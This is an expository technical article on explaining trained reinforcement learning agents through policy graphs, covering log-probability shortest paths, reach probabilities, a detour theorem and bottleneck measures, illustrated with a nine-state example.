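# Shortest paths and bottleneck states as explanations of reinforcement learning agents

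## How an agent's behaviour becomes a graph

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. The agent receives numerical rewards for its actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Li, 2019) lists Go, Atari video games, a robot hand and data-centre cooling among the things such agents have learned to handle. Training often produces a large neural network, and people can learn very little about what the agent tends to do by reading the network's weights. One response is to map the agent's behaviour instead. The map has a point for every situation the agent can be in and an arrow for every move it makes, labelled with the move's probability. This is a graph in the mathematical sense, so standard graph tools apply to it. Shortest-path algorithms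 find the agent's likely routes, and bottlenecks are points that many of those routes share.

The map is meant to show which routes the agent takes to reward and where those routes converge or divide. Much of the work on explaining agents has a different aim. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of moves or one action in one situation. A common way to explain a single action is to score the features of the input, such as an opponent's position, by how much each influenced the choice. Some of these scoring techniques come from work on classifiers, which make one decision and stop, whereas an agent's decision matters mostly because of what it leads to.

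Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents on a small version of Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating food and the other for catching the ghost. On a given board, the two might well make the same next move because of the same feature, the nearby ghost, but their next ten moves would take them to different places. A graph of moves can show that difference, but not which part of the screen led an agent to choose a move, so neither a graph nor a feature-based explanation can replace the other.

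### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, introduces it with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. At each time step the agent receives a **state**, a description of its situation. The robot's state is only its battery charge, high or low. The agent then picks an **action**. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when its charge is low, go and recharge. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the robot's own motors and battery. It responds with a new state and a **reward**, a single number. The robot gets 1 for each can and −3 when its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

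The agent's aim is a large **return**, the sum of rewards from now on, and not merely a large next reward. Many formulations discount the later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When a task has a natural end, as a game does, one run from start to finish is called an episode, and the state that ends it is a terminal state. The textbook advises designers to reward only what they want the agent to achieve. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning but not for capturing pieces. Such rewards don't specify how the agent should reach the goal, so someone has to find out afterwards which route it took.

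What happens next depends on two probabilities. The agent's **policy** π(a|s) gives the probability that it chooses action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The **transition probability** p(s′|s,a) is a property of the world, and gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) illustrates the difference with a short chain of states and a policy that picks "right" in every state. The agent is certain to choose "right", but the probability that this moves it to the next state is a separate quantity. Other players count as part of the world, so the ghost's random steps in Pac-Man are included in p, even though a spectator would call them decisions.

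These probabilities suffice only if the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. This is the Markov property, and Sutton and Barto treat it as a restriction on what counts as a state. A single frame of the video game Pong does not have this property, since it does not show which way the ball is moving. Luss and colleagues gave their Pong agent the difference between successive frames, which makes motion visible.

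### One table from a policy and a world

An observer who only wants to know where the agent goes next can merge the two probabilities. For each pair of states, take every action in turn, multiply the probability that the agent picks it by the probability that it leads from the first state to the second, and add up:

f(s,s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · p(s′|s,a)

Some numbers for the can-collecting robot make this concrete. Suppose that a search begun on a high charge leaves the charge high with probability 0.7. A search begun on a low charge leaves it low with probability 0.6 and otherwise drains the battery, after which the rescuer restores it to high. Waiting changes nothing, and recharging always works. Suppose also that the agent on a high charge searches half the time and waits half the time, while on a low charge it searches with probability 0.2, waits with 0.3 and recharges with 0.5. Then:

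- high to high: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85
- high to low: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
- low to high: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.58
- low to low: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.42

The probabilities out of each state add up to 1. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (Vidyasagar, 2023) describes the same operation on whole tables. Each action has its own table of transition probabilities, with one row per state. If the agent picks the first action in some state with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7, that state's row in the combined table is 0.3 times its row for the first action plus 0.7 times its row for the second. Under a deterministic policy, the state's row is a copy of its row for the chosen action. The result is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current state.

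The **policy graph** is this table in the form of a drawing. It has a node for each state and an arrow from s to s′ wherever f(s,s′) is above zero, labelled with that number. Luss and colleagues take f as their starting point and build their explanations on it. Terminal states need a convention, because a row has to add up to 1 even when nothing follows. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the end of the episode an arrow to itself with probability 1, and Vidyasagar does the same for the "win" and "lose" squares of a toy game of snakes and ladders. (The phrase "policy graph" also has an older and quite different use. In *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) the nodes are actions and the arrows are observations, so that the graph is the agent's control program and not a map of where it goes.)

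The construction needs a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. An agent that is still learning has a different table after every update. If memory makes an agent behave differently on two visits to the same place, that memory has to become part of the state, which can greatly increase the number of nodes.

The graph also depends on how the agent chooses actions from its policy. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Gradient-based Reinforcement Planning in Policy-Search Methods*, trained a probabilistic policy on a 10 × 10 maze whose shortest route to the goal takes 14 steps. When they always took the policy's most probable action, it found that route within a few rounds of training, but when they drew actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, the average path shortened much more slowly. One trained policy therefore yields two policy graphs, and the one worth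 explaining is the one that matches how the agent will run.

Merging the two tables discards information. In the robot's case, the 0.58 from low to high contains 0.5 from recharging and 0.08 from running the battery flat and waiting for rescue. The graph shows both events as one arrow, although only the second loses the robot 3 points. Vidyasagar's board game has a harmless example, where two of the four throws of the die from square 1 finish on square 5 and the table has a single entry of 0.5. Kwee and colleagues point out that in a deterministic world the merged table and the policy determine each other. This holds only if no two actions lead from the same state to the same next state. In other worlds, nobody can recover the agent's choices from the graph alone.

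The table also leaves out rewards. Vidyasagar keeps them in a separate list, which gives the expected reward for each state under the policy. To describe routes to reward, a researcher has to mark the rewarding states on the graph, either by hand or with a rule for how large a reward must be to count.

All of this is quick to do by hand for the robot, but a table for n states has n² entries, and the number of states in a game usually grows exponentially with the size of the board. Often nobody can write down the transition probabilities either, so the numbers on the arrows are estimates from simulated or recorded moves.

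### What the world permits and what the agent does

The policy graph is easy to confuse with the **world graph**, which has an arrow wherever some available action could take the agent from one state to another, whether or not the agent ever chooses that action. Sutton and Barto's diagram of the robot is a world graph. It shows every action in every state, with the consequences of each, and would be the same for any agent. The policy graph depends on the agent's choices, and Kwee and colleagues state that their merged table does not model the environment. Even Vidyasagar's small example, a single world with four states and two actions, allows 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies and infinitely many probabilistic ones.

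If the robot's new policy is always to search on a high charge and always to recharge on a low one, the entries for a high charge become 0.7 and 0.3, the entry from low to high becomes 1, and the arrow from low to low disappears. The robot could still wait on a low battery, but it never does under this policy.

Every arrow of the policy graph also appears in the world graph. The reverse holds only if the agent gives some probability, however small, to enough actions to cover every possible move. Many trained networks give every action a little probability, so the two graphs have the same arrows. All the information about the agent is then in the numbers on the arrows, and an analysis of only which states connect to which would describe only the world.

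*Probabilistic World Modeling with Asymmetric Distance Measure* (Song, 2024) puts weights on the world graph too, by having the agent choose uniformly at random among its actions. It calls the result the environment graph, on the grounds that the weights reflect the dynamics of the environment without bias. The weights seem to be unbiased only between actions. With the numbers above, a robot choosing uniformly among its three actions on a low charge moves to a high charge with probability (0.4 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.47. Adding a second charging station, and so a fourth action with the same effect as the third, raises this probability to 0.60, although the robot can reach no new states. Random behaviour is still a policy, and its graph depends on how the designer happened to define the set of actions.

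The distinction matters because shortest paths and bottlenecks exist in both graphs but mean different things in each. Li uses the shortest path through a network of links with known costs as an example of a task for an agent to learn. That path is a property of the network, and the agent succeeds by following it. A policy graph describes an agent that has finished learning, and a short path in it is one the agent is likely to take, however roundabout or costly. Similarly, Luss and colleagues distinguish their method from earlier work that located bottlenecks by random walks and used them to help agents learn. A doorway between two rooms can be a bottleneck of the building but irrelevant to an agent that never leaves the first room.

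### A nine-state example

The following sections return to one small policy graph. Every episode begins in S, which leads to a junction J. From J the agent goes to A with probability 0.4, or to one of three states b1, b2 and b3 with probability 0.2 each. A leads to a rewarding region R1. All three b states lead to B, which leads to a second rewarding region, R2. Each region is a single state here. R1 and R2 give the same undiscounted reward, and reaching either ends the episode.

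Each row of the table gives the present state and each column the next one. Blank cells are zeros.

| From | S | J | A | b1 | b2 | b3 | B | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | | 1 | | | | | | | |
| J | | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | | |
| A | | | | | | | | 1 | |
| b1 | | | | | | | 1 | | |
| b2 | | | | | | | 1 | | |
| b3 | | | | | | | 1 | | |
| B | | | | | | | | | 1 |
| R1 | | | | | | | | 1 | |
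| R2 | | | | | | | | | 1 |

A blank cell means that this agent never took that step, though its world might permit it. For example, the agent might be able to step from A to B but never do so. The row for J is also ambiguous. The agent may have four actions there and choose among them with these probabilities, or it may have a single action whose outcome is random. Both give the same four numbers. The difference doesn't affect predictions of where the agent will end up, but it matters a lot for working out what the agent prefers.

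An episode starts in S. The row for S has only one entry, so the agent moves to J. The row for J has four entries, so the next state is chosen at random. If it is A, the row for A then leads to R1, where the agent collects its reward and the episode ends after three moves (S, J, A, R1).

In a second episode the agent again goes from S to J, but this time the random transition from J leads to b2. The row for b2 leads to B and the row for B leads to R2, so the episode is S, J, b2, B, R2. It is one move longer than the first and has the same return. If the transition from J had led to b1 or b3 instead, the agent would still have gone to B next, so only one state in the episode would have been different.

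## The agent's most likely routes

The probability that the agent follows a particular route is the product of the numbers on its arrows. In the nine-state example, the route S, J, A, R1 has probability 1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the route S, J, b2, B, R2 has probability 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. The **most likely path** between two states is the route with the largest product. Trying every route works for nine states, but the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Shortest-path algorithms find the best route without trying them all, but they need lengths that add up along a route, whereas probabilities are multiplied.

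### Turning probabilities into distances

Logarithms turn products into sums:

log(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ

A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the route with the largest product also has the largest sum of logarithms. These logarithms are all zero or negative, because no probability exceeds 1. Reversing the sign makes them zero or positive, and the largest sum becomes the smallest. So give each arrow the cost

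cost(s,s′) = −log f(s,s′)

If each step's weight is minus the logarithm of its probability, a route's total weight is minus the logarithm of the route's probability, so the route with the lowest total is the most likely one. With natural logarithms, a certain step has weight 0, a step of probability 0.5 has weight 0.693, and a step of probability 0.1 has weight 2.303. A route with total weight w has probability e⁻ʷ.

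Luss and colleagues define their paths on a "fully connected" graph, which has an arrow from every state to every other. They can do this because an impossible step has an infinite cost, so no route of finite cost includes one.

The conversion is old and many fields use it. *Interpretation and approximation tools for big, dense Markov chain transition matrices* (2014) applies it to models in ecology and evolution. Benvenuti and Hale (2026), in *Differential Privacy for Markov Chain State Trajectories*, use it to alter records of people's movements to protect privacy while keeping the records realistic. They call the result well known, but wrote a proof because they knew of no published one. Their version assumes that every state can eventually lead to every other, which is false of a task with terminal states. The argument above does not need that assumption.

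This kind of distance depends on direction. The distance from S to J is 0, but the distance from J to S is infinite because the agent never goes back.

### Dijkstra's algorithm on the nine states

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from one starting state to all the others. Each state has a provisional distance, which is zero for the start and infinite for the rest. In every round, the algorithm takes the state with the smallest provisional distance, makes that distance final, and checks whether any of its successors can be reached by a shorter route through it. Starting from S, the rounds go as follows.

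| Round | State made final | Cost | New provisional costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 0 | J: 0 |
| 2 | J | 0 | A: 0.916; b1, b2 and b3: 1.609 |
| 3 | A | 0.916 | R1: 0.916 |
| 4 | R1 | 0.916 | none |
| 5 | b1 | 1.609 | B: 1.609 |
| 6 | b2 | 1.609 | none |
| 7 | b3 | 1.609 | none |
| 8 | B | 1.609 | R2: 1.609 |
| 9 | R2 | 1.609 | none |

R1's cost of 0.916 is −ln 0.4, and R2's cost of 1.609 is −ln 0.2. A cost can become final in the round that selects it because no arrow has a negative cost, so a later route through a higher-cost state can't lower it.

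To recover the routes, the algorithm records each state's predecessor on the shortest path found to it. R1 leads back to A, then J, then S. R2 leads back to B, and B leads back to b1. States b2 and b3 offer equally short routes to B, but the algorithm processed b1 first. Luss and colleagues store one predecessor for each pair of states, so in a tie like this they would record only one of the three routes. Any later count of the shortest paths through b1 would then depend on the order in which the algorithm processed the states.

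Following the most probable arrow out of each state can miss the most probable route, though it would be simpler. Suppose A led to ten states with probability 0.1 each, and one of them also led to R2. The most probable first move from J would still be to A, but the route to R2 through A would have a probability of at most 0.04, compared with 0.2 through b1. Li shows the same failure in a road-like network, where the nearest neighbour of the starting point is not on the shortest path to the destination.

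### The cost of computing every pair

Many analyses require the most likely path between every pair of states, which means running the algorithm once from each state. Luss and colleagues give the total time as O(n² log n) for n states, meaning that it grows no faster than a constant multiple of n² log n.

That figure depends on the number of arrows, m. In a standard implementation, one run takes time proportional to (n + m) log n, so n runs take time proportional to n(n + m) log n. If every state has a few successors, m is a small multiple of n and the total is indeed of order n² log n. But if every state can lead to every other, m is close to n² and the total is of order n³, even in an implementation designed for such graphs. For 10,000 states, n² log n is roughly a billion and n³ is a trillion.

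The games that Luss and colleagues studied have few arrows per state. In their small Pac-Man, the player has at most four moves and the ghost at most three, so each board has at most 12 successors. Their bound therefore fits their experiments, but it fits the fully connected graph in their definition only if the software skips the infinite-cost arrows. Benvenuti and Hale use the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which computes the distances between all pairs of states together and takes n³ steps regardless of the number of arrows. Every method that stores all the distances also needs a table with n² entries.

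Dropping rare moves makes a dense graph sparser. *Interpretation and approximation tools for big, dense Markov chain transition matrices* suggests finding the most likely path between two states and excluding every move less probable than the least probable move on that path, which keeps the path intact. In the nine-state example, the path to R1 would set the threshold at 0.4, which would remove all three arrows from J to the b states. R2 would then be unreachable in the graph, although the agent ends most of its episodes there.

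### The likeliest path and the likeliest destination

The most likely path from S to a reward ends in R1, but the agent reaches R2 more often because the three routes to R2 each have probability 0.2, for a total of 0.6. A viewer who saw only the most likely path would predict R1 and be wrong in six episodes out of ten. The **reach probability** of a region is the total probability of all routes to it. It is higher for R2, which is the correct prediction. The next section shows how to compute it in general.

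The most likely path also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose b1, b2 and b3 differ only in some detail, such as the position of a ghost that no longer matters. Without that detail, they would be a single state b, reached from J with probability 0.6. The most likely path would then be S, J, b, B, R2. The agent's behavior and reach probabilities would not change, but the shortest path would end in the other region.

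Ocean data show that a small change in the starting point can greatly change the most likely path. In *Estimating the travel time and the most likely path from Lagrangian drifters*, O'Malley, Sykulski and colleagues (2020) divided the sea surface into cells and estimated transition probabilities from the tracks of more than 20,000 drifting buoys. They then computed the most likely paths to south-east Africa from two points in the North Pacific, one degree of longitude apart. The two paths crossed the Pacific by very different routes, and the expected travel times were 21.2 and 11.4 years. To test how much such results depend on the grid, they repeated the analysis with the grid rotated at random. A policy graph built from grouped states needs a similar test, with the states grouped in different ways.

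Single paths pose the same problem in model checking, which tests automatically whether a system meets a formal requirement. When a probabilistic system breaks a rule such as "fail with probability at most 0.5", one path rarely proves it. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) defines the evidence as a set of paths whose total probability is high enough. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) collects such a set with algorithms that list the shortest path, the second shortest and so on. To prove that the agent reaches R2 more than half the time, this method would need all three routes, since two of them total only 0.4. An explanation could also show several paths with their probabilities, though in a graph with loops the list may be endless.

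### Certain steps, random steps and pauses

The logarithmic cost measures how unlikely a route is. Twenty certain steps add nothing to it, while one step that the agent takes with probability one half adds 0.693. The two ends of a long corridor are therefore at distance zero if the agent always walks straight through, and a state one step away can be farther than that if the agent goes there only half the time.

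Randomness in the environment lowers a path's probability, just as randomness in the agent's choices does. If a ghost chooses among three equally likely moves on each of twenty turns, any one sequence of boards has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 billion, even when the player's own moves are completely predictable. An observer may never see even the most likely path through such a game. That path can still be a useful illustration, but its probability is a poor measure of how consistently the agent acts.

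Pauses cause a subtler distortion. Suppose the agent has to pass through twenty states in a row, and in each one has a 10% chance of staying put for a step, perhaps because the floor is slippery. It always gets through eventually, but the path with no pauses has probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or a negative log probability of 2.107. The other 88% is spread over journeys through the same twenty states with one or more pauses, which the algorithm treats as different paths. It would therefore choose a rival route that the agent takes only 20% of the time without pausing.

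The repair is to ask where the agent goes when it leaves a state, and to ignore how long it waits. For each state that is not terminal, remove the arrow from the state to itself and divide the others by the probability of leaving:

g(s,s′) = f(s,s′) / (1 − f(s,s))

In the example, each onward step now has probability 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the whole passage has probability 1. The product of the adjusted probabilities along a route is the total probability of following it with any number of pauses.

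*Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) gives an example in which pauses change which path is most probable. A system takes a left branch with probability 0.4 or a right branch with probability 0.6. At each step it then pauses with probability 0.5 on the left and 0.99 on the right. The six most probable paths all go left, with probabilities from 0.2 down to 0.00625, while the best path on the right has probability 0.006. Conditioning each step on the system leaving its current state removes the effect of the pauses, and the probabilities are again 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right.

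Longer loops, such as pacing between two squares, need a more extensive fix. Andrés and colleagues identify each group of states that can all reach one another and replace the movement inside it with direct transitions to its exits, which leaves the reach probabilities unchanged. This doesn't help with the nine-state example, because the routes to R2 diverge without looping. R2 still has three routes with a probability of 0.2 each, and the most likely path still leads to R1.

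Removing pauses also removes information when the agent waits on purpose. An agent that stands by a door until a guard leaves would then look the same as one that walks straight through.

### Steps, time and a distance relative to the policy

The simplest alternative measure of how far the agent travels is the number of steps on the shortest route. Another is the expected time to arrival, which includes pauses and wandering. For R1, the expected time is infinite because the agent never arrives in 60% of episodes, so the average has to cover only the episodes in which it does.

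O'Malley and colleagues calculate the expected time along a given path. If the buoy can leave cell s only for s′, at each time step it either stays, with weight f(s,s), or moves, with weight f(s,s′). The expected time to get from s to s′ is therefore f(s,s)/f(s,s′) + 1. For the agent with a 10% chance of pausing, this gives 0.1/0.9 + 1 = 1.11 steps per state, or 22.2 for the whole passage. O'Malley and colleagues apply this correction only to the travel time and choose the path with the uncorrected probabilities. In their results, a long route along strong Atlantic currents takes an expected 0.7 years, while the shorter, more direct return takes 4.8 years.

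Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks*, define a third measure, the π-distance, where π stands for the policy:

D(s,s′) = log_γ E[γ^ℓ]

Here ℓ is the number of steps on a path from s to s′ with no reward before its end, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over the paths that the policy produces. The proof takes this average only over paths that reach s′. If everything is deterministic, the π-distance is the number of steps. Otherwise it gives short paths extra weight. For example, if the agent takes 2 steps half the time and 10 steps the other half, the ordinary average is 6, but with γ = 0.9 the π-distance is about 5.2.

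The measures give these values for the examples so far, again with γ = 0.9:

| Journey | −log cost | −log cost without pauses | Steps | Expected time, if it arrives | π-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty certain steps | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One outcome of a coin flip | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty states, 10% chance of pausing | 2.107 | 0 | 20 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| S to R1 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
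| S to R2 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All of them place R1 nearer to S than R2, so none would tell a reader that R2 is the more common destination.

### What a detour proves

Someone who sees an agent take a roundabout route may guess that it has a reason. Sohn and colleagues prove a theorem relevant to this guess, although they aimed to speed up training by penalising agents for moving back and forth. Their shortest-path constraint concerns journeys between initial states and rewarding states, with no reward on the way. A policy satisfies the constraint if, for every stretch of such a journey, no other policy has a smaller π-distance between the two ends. They prove that an optimal policy, one with the highest possible expected return, satisfies the constraint.

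With a single goal the reasoning is short. An agent that receives one reward R after T steps has a return proportional to γᵀR, so any avoidable delay lowers it. With several goals and random events the argument needs more care. The main text gives the theorem for any Markov decision process, but the full set of conditions, partly in an appendix, is narrower:

- The discount factor γ is below 1, so that delay matters.
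- At every initial state, and every rewarding state that the optimal policy visits, the reward there plus γ times the best expected return from there is positive. This excludes tasks in which the agent can only choose the least bad outcome and might do well to postpone it.
- Some optimal policy and some shortest-path policy have the same probability of meeting each rewarding state first.
- The optimal policy never visits the same state twice.

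(The formula for the last condition is stricter than the explanation in words. It requires the expected number of visits to be exactly 1 for every state that the policy ever visits, which would exclude an agent that visits A in only 40% of episodes. The verbal version is probably the intended one.)

The third condition excludes risky shortcuts. Suppose one route to the goal takes 2 steps but drops the agent into a pit nine times out of ten, while another takes 10 steps and is safe. The first is much shorter when it succeeds, but an optimal agent would still take the second, because a small chance of an early reward is worth less here than a certain later one.

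When all the conditions hold, a policy with an avoidable detour is not optimal for that reward and discount factor. Training may have stopped too early, or the agent may still choose some actions at random, which lengthened the path in the 10 × 10 maze of the previous section. The detour therefore doesn't show that the agent is seeking something on the longer route. If a condition fails, the policy may be optimal after all, since a small reward along the way or a penalty on the direct route could make the detour worthwhile.

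Identifying a detour also requires knowing that a shorter route exists in the world, and the policy graph contains only the moves that the agent makes. Sohn and colleagues found the shortest distance between states too hard to compute in large games, so they trained a separate network to judge whether one state is reachable from another within a fixed number of steps. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the trajectories with high penalties showed the agent going back and forth between a ladder and a corner of the room. This movement looks more like wasted effort than pursuit of a hidden goal, though we can't be sure from the trajectories alone.

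The absence of detours is also weak evidence, because the theorem holds in only one direction. Suppose the agent in the nine-state example can choose freely at J, its world offers no shorter routes, and γ is 0.9. A reward of 1 is worth 0.81 in R1, three steps away, and 0.729 in R2, four steps away, so an optimal agent would always choose A. This agent goes to R2 in 60% of episodes and loses some return each time, yet it always takes the shortest route to the region where it ends.

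## What makes a state a bottleneck, and which reward it leads to

The most likely path from S leads to R1, although most episodes end in R2, and a list of every route soon becomes too long to read. Bottlenecks, the states that many or all routes between two parts of the graph pass through, give a shorter description. In the nine-state example, the two obvious candidates are J, which every episode passes through, and B, which every episode that ends in R2 passes through. Researchers have defined bottlenecks in several ways, and which of these two states matters more depends on the definition.

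### Subgoals for a learning agent

The idea of a bottleneck comes from attempts to speed up learning. An agent that is rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before first reaching it. It would learn faster if it could practise reaching a few useful places on the way and then treat each of these journeys as a single action. Such a journey is usually called an option, and it consists of the states where the agent may start it, a policy to follow and a rule for when to stop. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for finding options. Its typical bottlenecks are a doorway between two rooms and a key that opens the way to other levels of a video game.

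McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for states that the agent visits often on successful attempts at a task but not on unsuccessful ones. Menache, Mannor and Shimkin (2002), in *Q-Cut*, had the agent build a map of its own history and search it for the narrowest places. Şimşek and Barto (2004), in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for "access states", such as an elevator or an airport, which lead to regions that are otherwise hard to reach. They argued that an agent that learns to reach such states can explore distant regions more easily and can reuse the skill when the reward changes, since getting to a doorway helps with any task in the room beyond it.

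The second reason is a drawback when explaining a trained agent. Klissarov and colleagues point out that bottlenecks mostly reflect which transitions are possible, not where the rewards are. Applying the same formulas to the policy graph instead of the world graph gives the bottlenecks of one particular agent, though some of the results are surprising.

### Counting visits

McGovern and Barto's score is the diverse density of a state. As Klissarov and colleagues write it, the score multiplies together one factor for each recorded run τ:

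DD(s) = ∏ P(s ∈ τ) over successful runs × ∏ (1 − P(s ∈ τ)) over unsuccessful runs

In a world with few enough states to list, P(s ∈ τ) is the number of times s appears in the run divided by the run's length. Suppose that only R2 counts as success in the nine-state example, and take three runs, one to R2 through b1, one to R2 through b2 and one to R1. Each successful run contains five states, so B scores 1/5 × 1/5 × 1 = 0.04. J also appears in the unsuccessful run, which has four states, so it scores 1/5 × 1/5 × 3/4 = 0.03. Every further run to R1 multiplies J's score by 3/4 and leaves B's unchanged. Both b1 and b2 score zero, because each is missing from one successful run. J scores lower than B because it leads to both regions, which is the property that makes it interesting here.

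Someone also has to sort the runs into successes and failures, which makes little sense when both regions give the same reward. Klissarov and colleagues describe a later variant that avoids this by looking for states the agent visits repeatedly while solving many tasks with different goals.

Visit counts depend heavily on how the agent moves. Bar, Talmon and Meir (2020), in *Option Discovery in the Absence of Rewards with Manifold Analysis*, use a standard result about random walks on graphs whose connections run both ways. In the long run, a walker that always moves to a randomly chosen neighbour spends this share of its time in state s:

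π₀(s) = d(s) / Σ d

Here d(s) is the number of neighbours of s, and the sum runs over all states. In an open grid, the corners therefore get the fewest visits. A doorway gets no more visits than a corner, since it also has only two neighbours.

For example, two rooms of 5 × 5 cells might be joined by a one-cell doorway in the middle of the wall between them. The neighbour counts of all the cells add up to 164, and the doorway has two neighbours, so the random walker spends 2/164 of its time there, or about 1.2%, compared with 2.4% in a cell in the middle of a room. An agent that starts each episode in a random cell of one room and walks directly to a random cell of the other must pass through the doorway every time. Its routes contain 9.4 cells on average, so the doorway gets almost 11% of the visits, nearly nine times the random walker's share.

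This result holds for a walker that chooses among neighbouring cells. If it chooses among four directions and stays where it is when it bumps into a wall, it spends the same share of its time in every cell. The figures depend on how the designer defined the actions, as with the can-collecting robot's random policy. Neither kind of random walk visits the doorway often enough to make it stand out.

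Şimşek and Barto (2004) nevertheless found doorways from random walks. They defined the novelty of a state as 1/√n, where n is the number of recent visits to it. The relative novelty of a visit is the ratio of the novelty of the states that follow it to the novelty of the states that came before, over about seven moves in each direction. A walker that crosses a doorway leaves cells it has just visited repeatedly and enters cells it has not visited lately, so the ratio tends to be high. In a two-room grid, the ratio exceeded 2 on 7.1% of visits to the doorway, compared with 0.6% of visits to other cells. The method then picked out the doorway in 25 of 30 runs with a learning agent, though they had calibrated it on the same grid. In a six-room grid, only 30% of the states it chose were doorways, and another 24% were one step away from one.

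### Cutting the graph in two

Menache and colleagues' approach starts from a pair of states, such as a start and a goal, and looks for the cheapest way to separate them. Klissarov and colleagues give the cost of a separation as

Cut(U) = Σ Σₐ p(j|i,a), over all arrows from a state i in U to a state j outside U

where U is any set of states that contains the start but not the goal. The set with the lowest cost gives the minimum cut, and the bottlenecks are the states at the far ends of the arrows that it cuts. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states. But the problem is equivalent to finding the largest flow that the graph can carry from start to goal, and fast algorithms exist for that.

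The inner sum treats all actions alike, including those the agent never takes, so this version describes the world. Replacing the inner sum with f(i,j) makes it describe one agent. In the nine-state example, the minimum cut between S and R2 then puts S, J, A and R1 on one side and everything else on the other. It cuts the three arrows from J to the b states, which have a total weight of 0.6, so the bottlenecks are b1, b2 and b3. The minimum cut between S and R1 cuts only the arrow from J to A, which has a weight of 0.4. Both cuts fall directly after J, which is the right place to look, but the definition counts the states that the cut arrows lead to as bottlenecks, so neither J nor B qualifies.

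The bottleneck depends on the arrow values. If every arrow has value 1, the cut with the smallest total value that separates S from R2 removes either the arrow into J or the arrow out of B, so the bottleneck is J or R2. The value of the minimum cut matches the probability of reaching the goal in this example because every episode visits J, but the two can differ. If an agent needed two successive steps of probability 0.5 to reach a goal, the minimum cut would have value 0.5, but the agent would get there only a quarter of the time.

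Methods based on cuts work best when few arrows lead from one region to another. *Skill characterization based on betweenness* (Şimşek and Barto, 2008) describes a grid with a shortcut, one extra move between two distant cells. Those cells are useful places to reach, but removing the shortcut leaves the grid connected, because the agent can still walk from one to the other. The paper gives this grid and Tic-Tac-Toe as cases where these methods fail.

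### Counting shortest paths

Their own proposal uses betweenness, a measure from the study of social networks. The betweenness of a state v is

b(v) = Σ wₛₜ · σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ, over all ordered pairs of different states s and t other than v

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and wₛₜ is a weight for how much the pair matters. If every weight is 1, this is plain betweenness. When three shortest paths tie, each counts as one third, so the result does not depend on which one an algorithm finds first.

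Şimşek and Barto used a world graph, in which each arrow's length is the expected cost of the move. On a policy graph the length is −log f instead, so betweenness counts the most likely paths. In the nine-state example, J lies on the paths from S to each of the seven states beyond J, so it scores 7. B lies on the paths to R2 from S, J and the three b states, so it scores 5. A lies on the paths to R1 from S and J, so it scores 2. Each b state lies on a third of the most likely paths for each of four pairs (from S or J to B or R2), so it scores 4/3.

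Most of J's seven pairs end in states that nobody would ask about, such as b2. The weights can remove them. In Tic-Tac-Toe, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that ended in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. Doing the same for paths that end in R1 or R2 changes the ranking:

| State | All pairs | Pairs ending in a reward | Pairs from S to a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 7 | 2 | 2 |
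| B | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| b1, b2, b3 (each) | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With reward weights, B moves into first place and J drops to a tie with A. B gets credit for five starting points, but three of them are the b states, where the agent is already on its way to R2. Betweenness gives each pair of states the same weight, however rarely the agent travels between them. The last column counts only journeys from S, where every episode begins, and J is first again. Anyone who calls a state the main bottleneck therefore needs to say which journeys they counted.

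In Tic-Tac-Toe, the reward-weighted scores also tend to peak near the end of the game. The opponent completed a row if it could, blocked the agent if not, and played at random if it could do neither. On the highest-scoring board, the agent could create a fork in two ways, which would give it a chance to win on its next turn. The agent could also create a fork immediately at nine other peaks. Şimşek and Barto also found peaks they call "trivial", at boards where the agent could win immediately. Like B, these boards are right next to the reward.

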